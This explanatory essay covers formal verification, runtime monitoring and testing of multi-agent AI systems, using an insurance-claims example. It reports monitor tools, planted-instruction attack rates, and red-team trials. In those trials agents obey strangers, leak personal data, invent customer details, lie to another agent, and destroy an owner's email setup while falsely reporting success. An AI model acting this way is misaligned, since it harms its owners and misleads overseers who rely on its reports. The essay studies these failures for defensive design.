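EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and P^NEXP-complete problems are at least as hard. No known method solves the Δ₂P-complete and PSPACE-complete ones without taking exponential time in the worst case. If a problem is undecidable, no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs.

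*Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, an overview by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, includes most of these results. When an agent has full information, a program can work backwards as it did for the payment rule, choosing the best action in each state separately. With partial information, the agent must take the same action in all states that look the same to it, so the program may have to try whole strategies. An agent that can tell 20 situations apart and has three actions in each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, strategies.

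The two entries for compact descriptions with partial information come from different formats. In the format that Bulling and colleagues discuss, engineers still list each agent's own states, so a strategy is short enough to write down. In the format that He and colleagues use, variables describe those states too. An agent with 30 variables can be in about a billion states, and a strategy needs an action for every one. Their result corrects an earlier paper that put the problem in a lower complexity class.

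Model-checking ATL is undecidable when agents have full memory but only partial information. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, proved this with a three-agent game in which two agents try to avoid an error state forever. Each must act the same way after any two histories that look the same to it. The game is designed so that this constraint forces the pair to imitate a computer program step by step, and they can avoid the error forever exactly when the program never halts. Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so no method can decide every ATL question of this kind.

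### Conditions that are easy to lose

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for specifying and checking agents, includes a table of these costs. Two entries are misleading summaries of the original results.

The table gives the cost of ATL with full information as polynomial in the number of agents. That is wrong if the number can grow. With n states, k agents and up to d actions each, Bulling and colleagues put the number of steps at up to

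n × dᵏ

Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, and ten have more than a million. The check is fast only relative to the length of the list of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The list can be shorter if some agents are interchangeable. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) builds models that group agents by role. If only the number of agents choosing each action matters, ten identical agents with four actions each have 286 joint actions.

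The table also lists ATL with partial information as undecidable but omits the condition that agents have full memory, which the survey's text includes. Without memory, the problem is hard but decidable, as Jamroga and Dix showed in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, which corrects their earlier result.

AI agents fall between these cases. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) shows that memory of a fixed size keeps the problem in the same complexity class as no memory, but allowing any finite amount makes it undecidable again. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in principle its memory has a fixed size. But ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ different texts, far too many to search. An agent that carries over only four yes-or-no fields from one step to the next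 has just 16 possible memory states, which is another reason to prefer structured handoffs.

Some arrangements of information also make the problem decidable for agents with full memory. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves this for hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one down sees. The insurer could arrange its own staff and agents this way. The parties to a claim cannot all be ranked this way, because the personal agent reads the driver's email, the insurer reads past claims, and neither sees both.

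None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other hardness results had assumed and which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The undecidability proof and the exponential lower bounds in the table need no such assumption. Polynomial-time methods for the Δ₂P-complete and PSPACE-complete problems would imply that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

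All these complexity classes describe worst cases. *Easy Yet Hard*, an overview of complexity results for such logics, warns that they are often far from the difficulty people meet in practice. For partial information, however, *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that experiments so far confirm that these checks are hard.

### Combining local proofs

Assume-guarantee contracts can avoid the joint search. Engineers prove that each part meets its own contract, then check that the contracts fit together. For the $5,000 rule, the contracts could be:

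| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Officers keep their keys private | Only an officer can enter an approval |
| Approval record | Only an officer can enter an approval | "Approved" appears only while an officer's approval of that payment is in force |
| Payment service | "Approved" appears only while an officer's approval of that payment is in force | No payment above $5,000 leaves without such an approval |

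Each guarantee supplies the next part's assumption. Together they prove that if officers keep their keys private, no payment above $5,000 leaves without an officer's approval. The insurer has to support the assumption about the keys by other means, such as training and hardware tokens.

Contracts can greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. Suppose a system has ten parts with 20 states each, and a contract uses ten states to describe everything that matters about a part's surroundings. Each check then covers 200 combinations, so all ten checks cover 2,000, compared with about 10 trillion for the whole system at once. The hard part is writing contracts that are small enough to check and strong enough to be useful.

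Proofs about contracts need care when each contract depends on the other. Suppose Cedar promises to repair the car if the insurer pays, and the insurer promises to pay if Cedar repairs the car. If each waits for the other, both have kept their promises and the car stays broken. Circular reasoning can be valid for rules about what must never happen, provided that neither side can be the first to break its promise. For promises that something will eventually happen, one side has to act first without relying on the other.

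### Two payments of $3,000

A repair costs $6,000, and the shop sends one invoice for parts and another for labour, each for $3,000. The assessment agent may approve invoices of up to $3,000, so it approves both. The payment service requires a person's approval only for payments above $5,000, so it pays both. The insurer has spent $6,000 and no person has looked at the claim.

A model checker would correctly report that the system obeys every rule. The error is in the specification, which limits a single payment although the insurer wanted a person to look at every expensive claim. The rule should have been

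G (total paid on the claim > $5,000 → approved)

As with the two approvals of $2,000, something has to keep a total for the claim. Here, the payment service does. If it counts in steps of $100 up to $10,000, the total has 101 possible values, and a service with 20 states becomes one with 2,020. The service must also add each payment to the total before it checks the next request. Otherwise, it could check two requests that arrive together against a total of zero.

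A dishonest shop could still report the damage as two accidents and keep each claim below the limit. A limit on each shop's total would catch that, but it would also stop an honest shop that repairs three cars in a week. The insurer should add up claims by car if it wants a person to judge expensive repairs, and by shop and month if it wants to limit its losses to a fraudulent shop. Model checking can show that a system stays within either limit, but people have to decide which one they need.

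### Translating plain language into logic

Few claims managers can write temporal logic, but a language model could translate their rules into it. The published figures that Dantas and colleagues cite are a reason for caution, although several are old.

| Task | Model or tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing planning problems in a formal language | GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without examples | 96.1% had valid syntax; 24.8% had the right meaning |
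| The same | Best model trained for the task | 34.2% had the right meaning |
| Translating requirements into temporal logic | nl2spec, a tool from 2023 | 44.4% correct unaided; 86.11% when a user helped resolve ambiguities |
| Judging whether plans conform to a specification | GPT-5, in a 2025 study | F1 score of 96.3% |

The rows measure different things. Planning problems describe a starting point and a goal, whereas a safety rule limits what may happen on the way. In the study behind the GPT-5 result, GPT-5 translated plans and requirements into formal models for a checker. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, measures the final judgement. Nobody verified that the formal models had the right meaning. Current models probably translate much better than GPT-4o did, but these figures cannot show by how much.

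In the first test, nearly every output had valid syntax, but about three quarters of those outputs had the wrong meaning. Software catches bad syntax automatically, but it will accept a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning and may then prove it. Dantas and colleagues, whose main literature search ended in May 2026, found no study of open-ended tasks with an error rate below 10% for meaning.

Even the short payment rule is ambiguous. "Prior human approval" could mean that an officer's approval is in force when the money leaves, as in the formula above, or only that an officer approved the payment at some earlier time. Under the second reading, the sequence with the withdrawn approval does not break the rule.

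One of the survey's research proposals is a program that would compare two candidate translations and look for a situation that satisfies one but not the other. It could then show the manager a question such as, "An officer approves $6,000 on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday. May the service pay on Wednesday?" The manager can answer without reading a formula. The program would find only differences between the candidates, so if every candidate considers each payment separately, it would never produce a question about two invoices for $3,000.

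### A language model inside a proof

To include an AI agent in a proof, engineers have to specify how its language model behaves. They can assume the model may take any action the agent's software allows, or estimate how often it takes each one.

AgentVerify, a 2026 tool in the survey, takes the first approach. It places the language model inside a conventional state machine, where the model may choose any available step at each point. A rule proved this way holds even if the model misreads the policy or obeys an instruction planted in a quote. It also holds if the model is replaced, as long as the surrounding software stays the same.

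If a proof has to allow for any behaviour by the model, it can show hardly anything useful about the model's own work. The model might do nothing, so the insurer cannot prove that an ordinary claim will ever be settled. The insurer can prove only what other parts of the system enforce, for instance that a claim goes to the officer after ten days without a decision.

Probabilities allow statements about likely outcomes. Suppose that each time the assessment agent looks at a valid claim, it approves it 70% of the time, wrongly refuses it 10% of the time, and asks for another document 20% of the time, after which it looks again. If x is the chance that it eventually approves the claim, then

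x = 0.7 + 0.2x

and x = 87.5%. If the agent may do anything, the same model shows only that it might approve, refuse or keep asking forever.

The 87.5% is reliable only if the three estimates behind it are. If an update raises wrong refusals to 20% and lowers approvals to 60%, x falls to 75%, but the old calculation still gives 87.5%. Showing that errors are rare also takes a lot of data. It takes about 3,000 correct decisions in a row to establish that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%, by the same reasoning as for the repair shop's quotes.

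The equation also assumes that the chances are the same at every look, but an agent that has already asked for three documents may be more likely to refuse. Engineers can add states for the number of requests so far, but they must then estimate the chances for each new state.

Attackers cause a further problem because they choose what the model reads. If a planted instruction works 1% of the time and the attacker can try 100 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Estimates from ordinary claims are of little use in predicting how often such attacks succeed. For limits that attackers have a reason to break, it is safer to assume that the model may do anything.

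### Contracts with probabilities

Contracts can include such estimates. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the guarantees of three parts, the chain rule gives the probability that all of them hold:

P(G₁) × P(G₂ given G₁) × P(G₃ given G₁ and G₂)

The second and third figures must come from cases in which the earlier guarantees held. If the insurer knows only how often each guarantee holds on its own, it can still use a lower bound. For k guarantees with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the probability that all hold is at least

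p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)

Three parts at 99% give at least 97%, however their failures are related. Twenty parts at 95% give at least 0%, which says nothing.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build on these two formulas. They argue that no single safety check is enough for an AI agent, because the information needed arrives at different times. They use three layers instead, and each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees. Their example is a care robot that visits patients' rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's wishes and the rules before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether the robot is certified to act in the conditions it finds, such as a restricted room or a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movements as it acts.

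An insurance claim has similar stages. The insurer can check a repair plan against the policy immediately, but it can't learn the state of the sensors until a mechanic removes the bumper. The argument supports checking at several points, but it doesn't show that every system needs exactly three layers, because a purely digital task may have no physical movement to control.

Bensalem and colleagues list three problems that must be solved before their design can become a usable standard. Steps within one run influence one another, so engineers cannot treat them as independent samples when they estimate probabilities. Conditions drift after deployment. The design also does not yet cover systems with several agents.

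*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies contracts to several agents, though these are small learning programs, not language models. In one task, a chess knight, a rook and a king press plates that open gates in a maze until the king can reach a throne. Each contract covers one subtask and sets a time limit and a required probability of success. The method trains an agent for each contract, measures its performance, and reassigns the work if necessary. If every agent meets its contract, the team meets its overall target. In all three benchmarks, the trained teams succeeded every time in the final evaluation.

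The guarantee depends on the assumption that agents without a current subtask can stay idle without interfering. This is easy to arrange in a maze where pieces can share a square. In a claims office, an agent working on other claims may fill the officer's queue and delay this claim, so that agent's contract would also have to limit how many cases it refers to the officer.

### Tools for checking agent designs

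AgentProof (2026), one of several recent tools that Dantas and colleagues describe, checks a workflow before anyone runs it. It reads designs from four common frameworks for building agents and turns each design into a graph of agents, tools and the connections between them. It also turns the rule into a small state machine. The payment rule needs three states: not approved, approved and violated. AgentProof then searches every combination of a node in the graph and a state of the rule. A graph with 5,000 nodes and a three-state rule has 15,000 combinations, and the tool handles graphs of that size in under a second.

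Of the 18 workflows AgentProof checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a human checkpoint. The sample is too small to tell us much about agent designs in general, but it shows that a lightweight check can find missing approvals in designs people have written. Ordinary tests may overlook a missing checkpoint if they follow only the usual path.

AgentProof requires the workflow to be defined in advance. If the assessment agent can decide during a claim to start a helper and give it access to payments, the helper is not in the graph. The insurer can forbid this, which makes the system easier to verify but less flexible. The insurer can also have conventional software check each new step as the system runs. Model checkers that follow an agent's plan step by step have so far handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task may take hundreds.

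Tools for systems with several agents are less developed. One from 2026 checks how a language model divides factory work among robots, looking for collisions and steps in the wrong order. Another looks for timing errors between agents, such as the withdrawn approval. The survey's main collection of 38 studies contains only two on verifying multi-agent systems, and both reduce the system to a single state machine. Neither uses ATL, so they don't cover what a coalition of agents could bring about. A later check found 11 relevant papers missing from the collection.

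### How much assurance should rest on proof?

The best argument for proof is that it covers cases nobody thought to test. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent's possible failures are open-ended, so testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need. But a proof covers only the rules someone has written down, so it can also miss a new kind of failure. Proving the original rule would not catch the two $3,000 invoices, though an ordinary trial with real invoices might have exposed them in a week.

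A proof establishes less when the system includes people. The insurer can model the officer as a component that may approve anything, and the $5,000 rule still holds, but this proves only that an officer entered an approval. An officer who approves 120 files without opening them satisfies the rule. If the insurer added "the officer has read the file" to the model, the proof would depend on an assumption that the insurer only hopes is true.

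Proof still works well for a few hard limits that conventional services enforce, such as the total paid on a claim or the sensor test required before the claim is closed. These rules are short, the services are simple enough to model accurately, and a breach is expensive. Claims about fairness or good judgement are poorly suited to proof because nobody has managed to state them precisely enough.

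The case also weakens when other organisations control parts of the system. The insurer can inspect every design in its own systems and forbid any change that has not been checked. Cedar, in the repair network, could prove that its quoting software satisfies a contract, but the insurer also needs evidence that Cedar is running that software, which trusted hardware might provide. A garage outside the network may offer neither the proof nor the evidence. The insurer can then assume that the garage's agent might send any message at any time. The payment rule still holds under this assumption, but the insurer cannot guarantee that the garage will repair the car properly.

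## What can monitoring and testing show?

The insurer cannot prove some things, such as whether a garage repaired the car properly, so it needs evidence from running the system. A runtime monitor checks real claims while agents work on them, and tests put trial claims through the system beforehand.

### Following one rule through a claim

Suppose the insurer requires its assessment agent to send a driver the reasons for a refusal before it closes the file. In temporal logic, with U for "until", the rule is

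G (refuse → (¬close U send reasons))

or "after any refusal, the file stays open until the reasons go out".

The monitor sits between the agent and its tools. It receives every action the agent proposes, and it needs to store only whether the agent still has to give the driver reasons.

| The agent proposes to | The monitor | Verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy | Allows it | Satisfied so far, since the agent has refused nothing |
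| Refuse the claim | Allows it | Still open, since the driver has no reasons yet |
| Close the file | Blocks it | Still open |
| Send the reasons | Allows it | Satisfied so far |
| Close the file | Allows it | Satisfied for good, since the claim is over |

If the monitor could only keep a log, the verdict after the third action would be "violated", and no later letter could change it. While the verdict is still open, a later action can settle it either way, but if the log ends first, the verdict becomes "violated" because the reasons never arrived.

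If a rule only required the agent to send reasons eventually, the monitor could never report a violation while the claim was running, because the agent could still send them later. Tying the duty to another action or a date solves this.

When an action would break a rule, the monitor can block it, replace it with a safe one or refer it to a person. It has to do this before the tool runs. If it detects a mistaken payment only from the bank's confirmation, it can raise an alarm, but the money has already been sent.

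### Two monitors for AI agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob waits for the user's answer.

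The rules caught more than 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. They stopped a household robot's agent from carrying out any of the dangerous tasks in the test, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. With the rules, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. The checks took milliseconds.

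However, the researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results show that the language can express known dangers, but they are weaker evidence about new ones. When OpenAI's o1, an older model, wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code and worked in five of the eight driving scenarios. The handwritten rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of these to be false alarms because the code was harmless. An insurer that sent every alarm to the claims officer would add to a queue that is already too long.

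*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) describes ContrAgent, a newer monitor that handles rules about the order of actions, like the one about reasons for a refusal. ContrAgent turns each rule into a small state machine that conventional software can run. One example requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes $50, ContrAgent rejects the refund and sends the agent the rule that applies and, where possible, instructions for what to do next.

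ContrAgent expresses its rules as assume-guarantee contracts, so its reports distinguish an agent's failure from a failure in its surroundings. If the assessment agent refuses a valid claim because the policy database returned an expired policy, the database violated the contract's assumption, and the agent may still have met its guarantee.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in areas such as banking and healthcare. The rules permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

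| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model checks each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model and the rules in the prompt made the agent safer mainly by blocking legitimate work as well. When the agent used a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the rules in the prompt blocked 45%. The weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a monitor cannot make an agent more capable.

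A monitor also catches only what its rules cover. Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to recorded runs and detected about 75% of the unsafe ones. Nearly all the misses came from gaps in the rules. On recorded attacks that hid instructions in documents, ContrAgent cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 48% to 11%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed the agent's reply, so there was no action to block. Two of the three ContrAgent researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

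### Why blocking unsafe actions may not complete the task

After the monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this in 2,970 conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents change flight bookings and shop orders for simulated customers under written rules. The agents used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

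In one design, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the rules. If this verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the software accepted the third so that the conversation could continue. A task counted as safely completed only if the final booking or order was correct and the agent had broken no rules.

Sah and colleagues report that verifiers intercepted 94% of rule-breaking actions for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The interceptions changed the results little, as the table shows.

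| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were just as low without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause them. In both designs, most completed tasks involved a violation. Agents with a verifier used between 2 and 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one, an increase called the "verifier tax".

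One cause was that the agent invented information. A customer in the shop was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's software accepted it. An audit found made-up details in 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the verifier stopping 94% of violations. The paper also describes the verifier's 94% as a share of actions in one place and of conversations in another, so that figure is weak evidence of how well the verifier worked.

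The other cause was poor recovery, as the agent failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. More turns would probably not have helped. In a separate trial in the shop, results stopped improving once agents had 30 turns, even when the limit rose to 80. In the few cases where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, so the agent was repeating its mistake.

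These rates probably do not apply to stronger agents. Both models completed less than 30% of the tasks without a verifier, and each model had to check its own work. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a more capable agent completed 90% of permitted tasks under exact rules but only 24% when a language model did the checking. The benchmarks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that weak agents and unreliable checkers explain more of the result than blocking does.

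An insurer should therefore count how many claims end correctly as well as how many actions it blocks. It could also send a claim to the officer after a second block, so that an agent's errors don't leave it open for months. Sah and colleagues propose that conventional software guard against invented details by rejecting any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The payment service could apply this check to policy numbers without interpreting the agent's request.

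### Violations that no party can see

All these monitors had access to everything their agents did. The insurer can give a monitor that access to its own agents, but not to Cedar's or the driver's. Each owner has a record only of the messages it sent or received.

In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh use a fish market to illustrate the problem. An auctioneer calls out a price, and each bidder answers yes or no. If exactly one bidder says yes, the auctioneer must sell to that bidder. If several do, the auctioneer may raise the price.

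Suppose the bidders answer by private message. If one says yes to $50 and the auctioneer then announces $60, that bidder cannot tell whether someone else also said yes or the auctioneer is cheating. The auctioneer can tell when a winning bidder refuses to pay, because the bidder made that promise directly to the auctioneer. Venkatraman and Singh prove that a group can check a third party's compliance if the members' combined records include all the relevant promises. For example, two bidders who compare messages would discover that only one of them had said yes. When everyone shouts their bids, anyone who hears them all can check compliance.

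In the fish market, the cheat knows about the violation, but when a system has several owners, nobody may know. Suppose the insurer's terms with Cedar require one of them to warn the driver that the parking sensors are off until they are tested. Each company's agent assumes that the other company sent the warning, so neither sends it. Neither company's record shows a warning, but each record would look the same if the other company had sent one. The driver received no warning and doesn't know that one was due.

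Attackers can exploit such gaps. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an attacker had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a different weekday. Each request looked ordinary, but together the answers gave the attacker the professor's calendar for the week. Tracing one of the leaks on Microsoft's test platform would also have required access to every agent's messages.

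Combining records would expose many of these violations, but the parties have reasons not to share their records. Cedar's messages reveal its wholesale prices, and the driver's contain private information. Venkatraman and Singh assume that messages arrive reliably and that nobody forges their timestamps. A party could still leave out an awkward message, because a signature can show that a message is genuine but not that a record is complete.

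### Promises that the other party can check

If the parties cannot share their records, they can at least arrange their duties so that whoever relies on a duty can tell whether the other party met it. Researchers on multi-agent systems use commitments for this. Singh and Chopra (2009), in *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

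It means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. The insurer's promise to pay Cedar for a repair could be

C(insurer, Cedar, Cedar reports a passed sensor test, insurer pays $1,200 within 14 days)

Its state depends only on messages between the two companies and the arrival of the money.

| Date | What happens | The commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The insurer sends its approval | Exists, but no payment is due yet |
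| 3 March | Cedar sends the signed test result | Becomes unconditional, with payment due by 17 March |
| 10 March | Cedar receives $1,200 | Ends, because the insurer has kept it |
| 18 March, if no money has come | The deadline has passed | The insurer has broken it |

Cedar can reach the verdict on 18 March without knowing whether the insurer's model misread the invoice or the officer was on holiday. This is useful when AI agents have different owners, because nobody has to inspect another company's model or guess its intentions.

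The commitment also lets the insurer choose how to pay. It can pay early or have another company take over the debt. Cedar can release the insurer or assign the money to a parts supplier. A monitor that checks for one fixed sequence of messages might report any of these as an error, although Cedar has no complaint. The deadline matters for the same reason as in the rule about refusals. Singh and Chopra point out that without one, a creditor may never learn that the debtor has failed to comply.

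They call a set of rules transparent if everyone can check the parties that owe them something. The fish market with private bids fails this test, and so do the insurer's terms about the warning. To repair them, the insurer could require

C(Cedar, insurer, Cedar removes a bumper, Cedar sends the insurer a copy of its warning to the driver within a day)

Only Cedar now has the duty, and the insurer will notice a missing copy as long as it knows when Cedar removed the bumper.

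Two honest parties can disagree about what they owe each other. Chopra's *Commitment Alignment* gives the example of a bookseller who cancels an offer while the customer's payment is on its way. The bookseller thinks the payment came too late, and the customer thinks the cancellation did. The same could happen on 3 March if the insurer withdraws its approval just as Cedar sends the test result.

A vector clock can show what each company knew when it sent a message. Each company keeps two counters, one for the insurer's events and one for Cedar's, and attaches both to every message. A company raises its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message. On receipt, it also adopts any higher count in the message.

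| Event | Insurer's counter | Cedar's counter |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer sends the approval | 1 | 0 |
| Cedar receives it | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar sends the test result | 1 | 2 |
| The insurer sends the withdrawal | 2 | 0 |

One message came after another if at least one of its counters is higher and neither is lower. The test result (1, 2) therefore came after the approval (1, 0). Neither the test result nor the withdrawal (2, 0) came after the other, so each company sent its message without having received the other's.

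Even with a clock, the companies need a rule for whether the insurer owes the money, for instance that a withdrawal counts only if Cedar receives it before sending the result. Chopra defines the effect of each kind of message, requires agents to pass on important news, and proves that timing and missing information then cause no such disagreements. The parties must also attach the same meaning to each message. One agent may treat an "offer" as binding while another treats it as an invitation to negotiate, especially when agents write in ordinary prose.

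Commitments can only be as reliable as the messages they depend on. If Cedar sends a false test result, the insurer owes the money according to the record, even though the sensors don't work. Pedestrians are not creditors in any of these commitments, so someone else has to demand the test for them.

### How many tests are enough?

Venkatraman and Singh note that one bad run is enough to prove that an agent can break a rule, but that its behavior in other circumstances remains uncertain however many runs go well. The insurer can therefore use tests to find faults and estimate how common they are, but not to establish that none remain.

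It also has to test the parts together, because in the team experiments the same model could behave well alone and badly in a group. When it tests the assessment agent alone, its staff write the quotes that the agent reads. In a real claim, Cedar's agent writes them, often in reply to a message the assessment agent has just sent, and one odd message can lead to another.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a claim passes through six parts, each of which may be in any of four versions because companies update at different times. There are

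4⁶ = 4,096

possible systems. Testing about 20 well-chosen combinations is enough to include every pair of versions at least once, but a fault that appears only when three particular versions meet could still go unnoticed.

Each combination also needs many runs. As with the assessment agent's decisions, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that fails that often would pass them all only 5% of the time:

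(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could still have up to 100 failures. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 1 in 630.

Testing all 4,096 combinations this thoroughly would take more than 12 million runs. If the insurer owns four of the six parts and fixes the version of each, only 16 combinations remain, which need 48,000 runs. It can't fix the versions of the other two parts, the driver's agent and the shop's agent.

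The bound applies only to the conditions of the test, so trials without planted instructions provide no evidence about attacks. The runs must also be independent. Repeating 30 claims 100 times each shows how reliably the system handles those 30, but gives the insurer little evidence about how it would handle the variety of real claims.

The insurer must also decide what counts as a failure. Many benchmarks check only the final result. Xiao and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark. Claude 3.7, an older model, got the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. There was no task that it completed all four times without breaking a rule.

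Most of the violations were of a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three areas correctly and by the rules every time. The insurer would have to decide in advance which violations are serious enough to fail a test.

### Trials of whole systems

Statistical tests cover situations that testers have thought of. To find others, researchers can have people try to make a system fail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead or break six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

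The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but sent the number when asked for the email that contained it. Other cases involved impersonation, wasted computing resources and unsafe habits that spread between agents. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge emails.

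In one case, an agent promised a stranger that it would keep a secret, then tried to delete the email that contained it. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its owner's local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A monitor that relied on the agent's report would have recorded a success, so a monitor should check the mailbox itself.

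Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, but they do not estimate how often the failures occur. Participants chose what to try, people prompted most of the agents' actions, and the software was an early, buggy version. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful insurer would allow, including the ability to change their own instructions. The cases are most useful for writing monitoring rules and designing scenarios for larger tests.

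Chugh and colleagues ran a more controlled trial with agents that belonged to different people. In one task, a professor's agent had to arrange a meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants, each of which had access only to its owner's calendar. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved the problem.

The professor's agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, and the seven other agents, using GPT-5.4, failed the task in all ten runs. The professor's agent handled each conversation separately, so it couldn't use what one assistant had said when writing to another. When all its conversations shared one memory, nine of ten runs succeeded. The models and the task were the same, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed the problem. But in another task, the shared memory led the professor's agent to send students updates about other people's meetings.

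A single uncooperative agent could also delay the group. It replied promptly but always had an excuse, and the meeting often moved to a later week because nobody had specified how many people had to attend. A repair shop's agent could similarly delay a claim by repeatedly proposing new inspection dates, without breaking any rule about payments or approvals. In a test with two GPT-5.4 agents, one falsely told the other that an existing appointment had been cancelled, and the lie worked in every run.

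With only ten runs per setting, these results can reveal large differences between designs but cannot show that a design is reliable. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

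## Who is responsible when the outcome is bad and no single part failed?

Tests miss some failures, so the parties to a claim need to know who will be responsible for them. Suppose the insurer and Cedar again each leave it to the other to warn the driver that the parking sensors are untested, so neither does. The driver relies on the sensors while reversing and injures a pedestrian, at a cost of $40,000.

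People who ask who is responsible may be asking about causes. Both companies' silence and the driver's reversing contributed to the injury. They may also want to know who is answerable, meaning who must explain the outcome and put things right. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. At the insurer, that could be a manager who never saw the claim. Legal liability is a separate matter and depends on whom the law requires to pay or face a penalty. In many countries, the driver's motor insurance would compensate the pedestrian first, even though nobody had warned the driver.

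An AI agent can cause harm, but it has no money to pay compensation, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer for the agent's actions.

### Causes and degrees of responsibility

By the simplest test of causation, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the insurer had sent the warning, the driver would have known about the sensors, so the insurer's silence was a cause, and so was Cedar's. But the test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by this test no single vote counts as a cause.

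In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause that allows hypothetical changes to other facts before testing whether an action made a difference. For example, if five voters in an 11 to 0 election had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote would have decided it. Each vote therefore counts as a cause. The definition also excludes actions that had no actual effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first, Billy's throw is not a cause, even though it would have broken the bottle a moment later.

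Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this definition into a number. If N is the smallest number of changes after which the outcome would depend on a party's action, that party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

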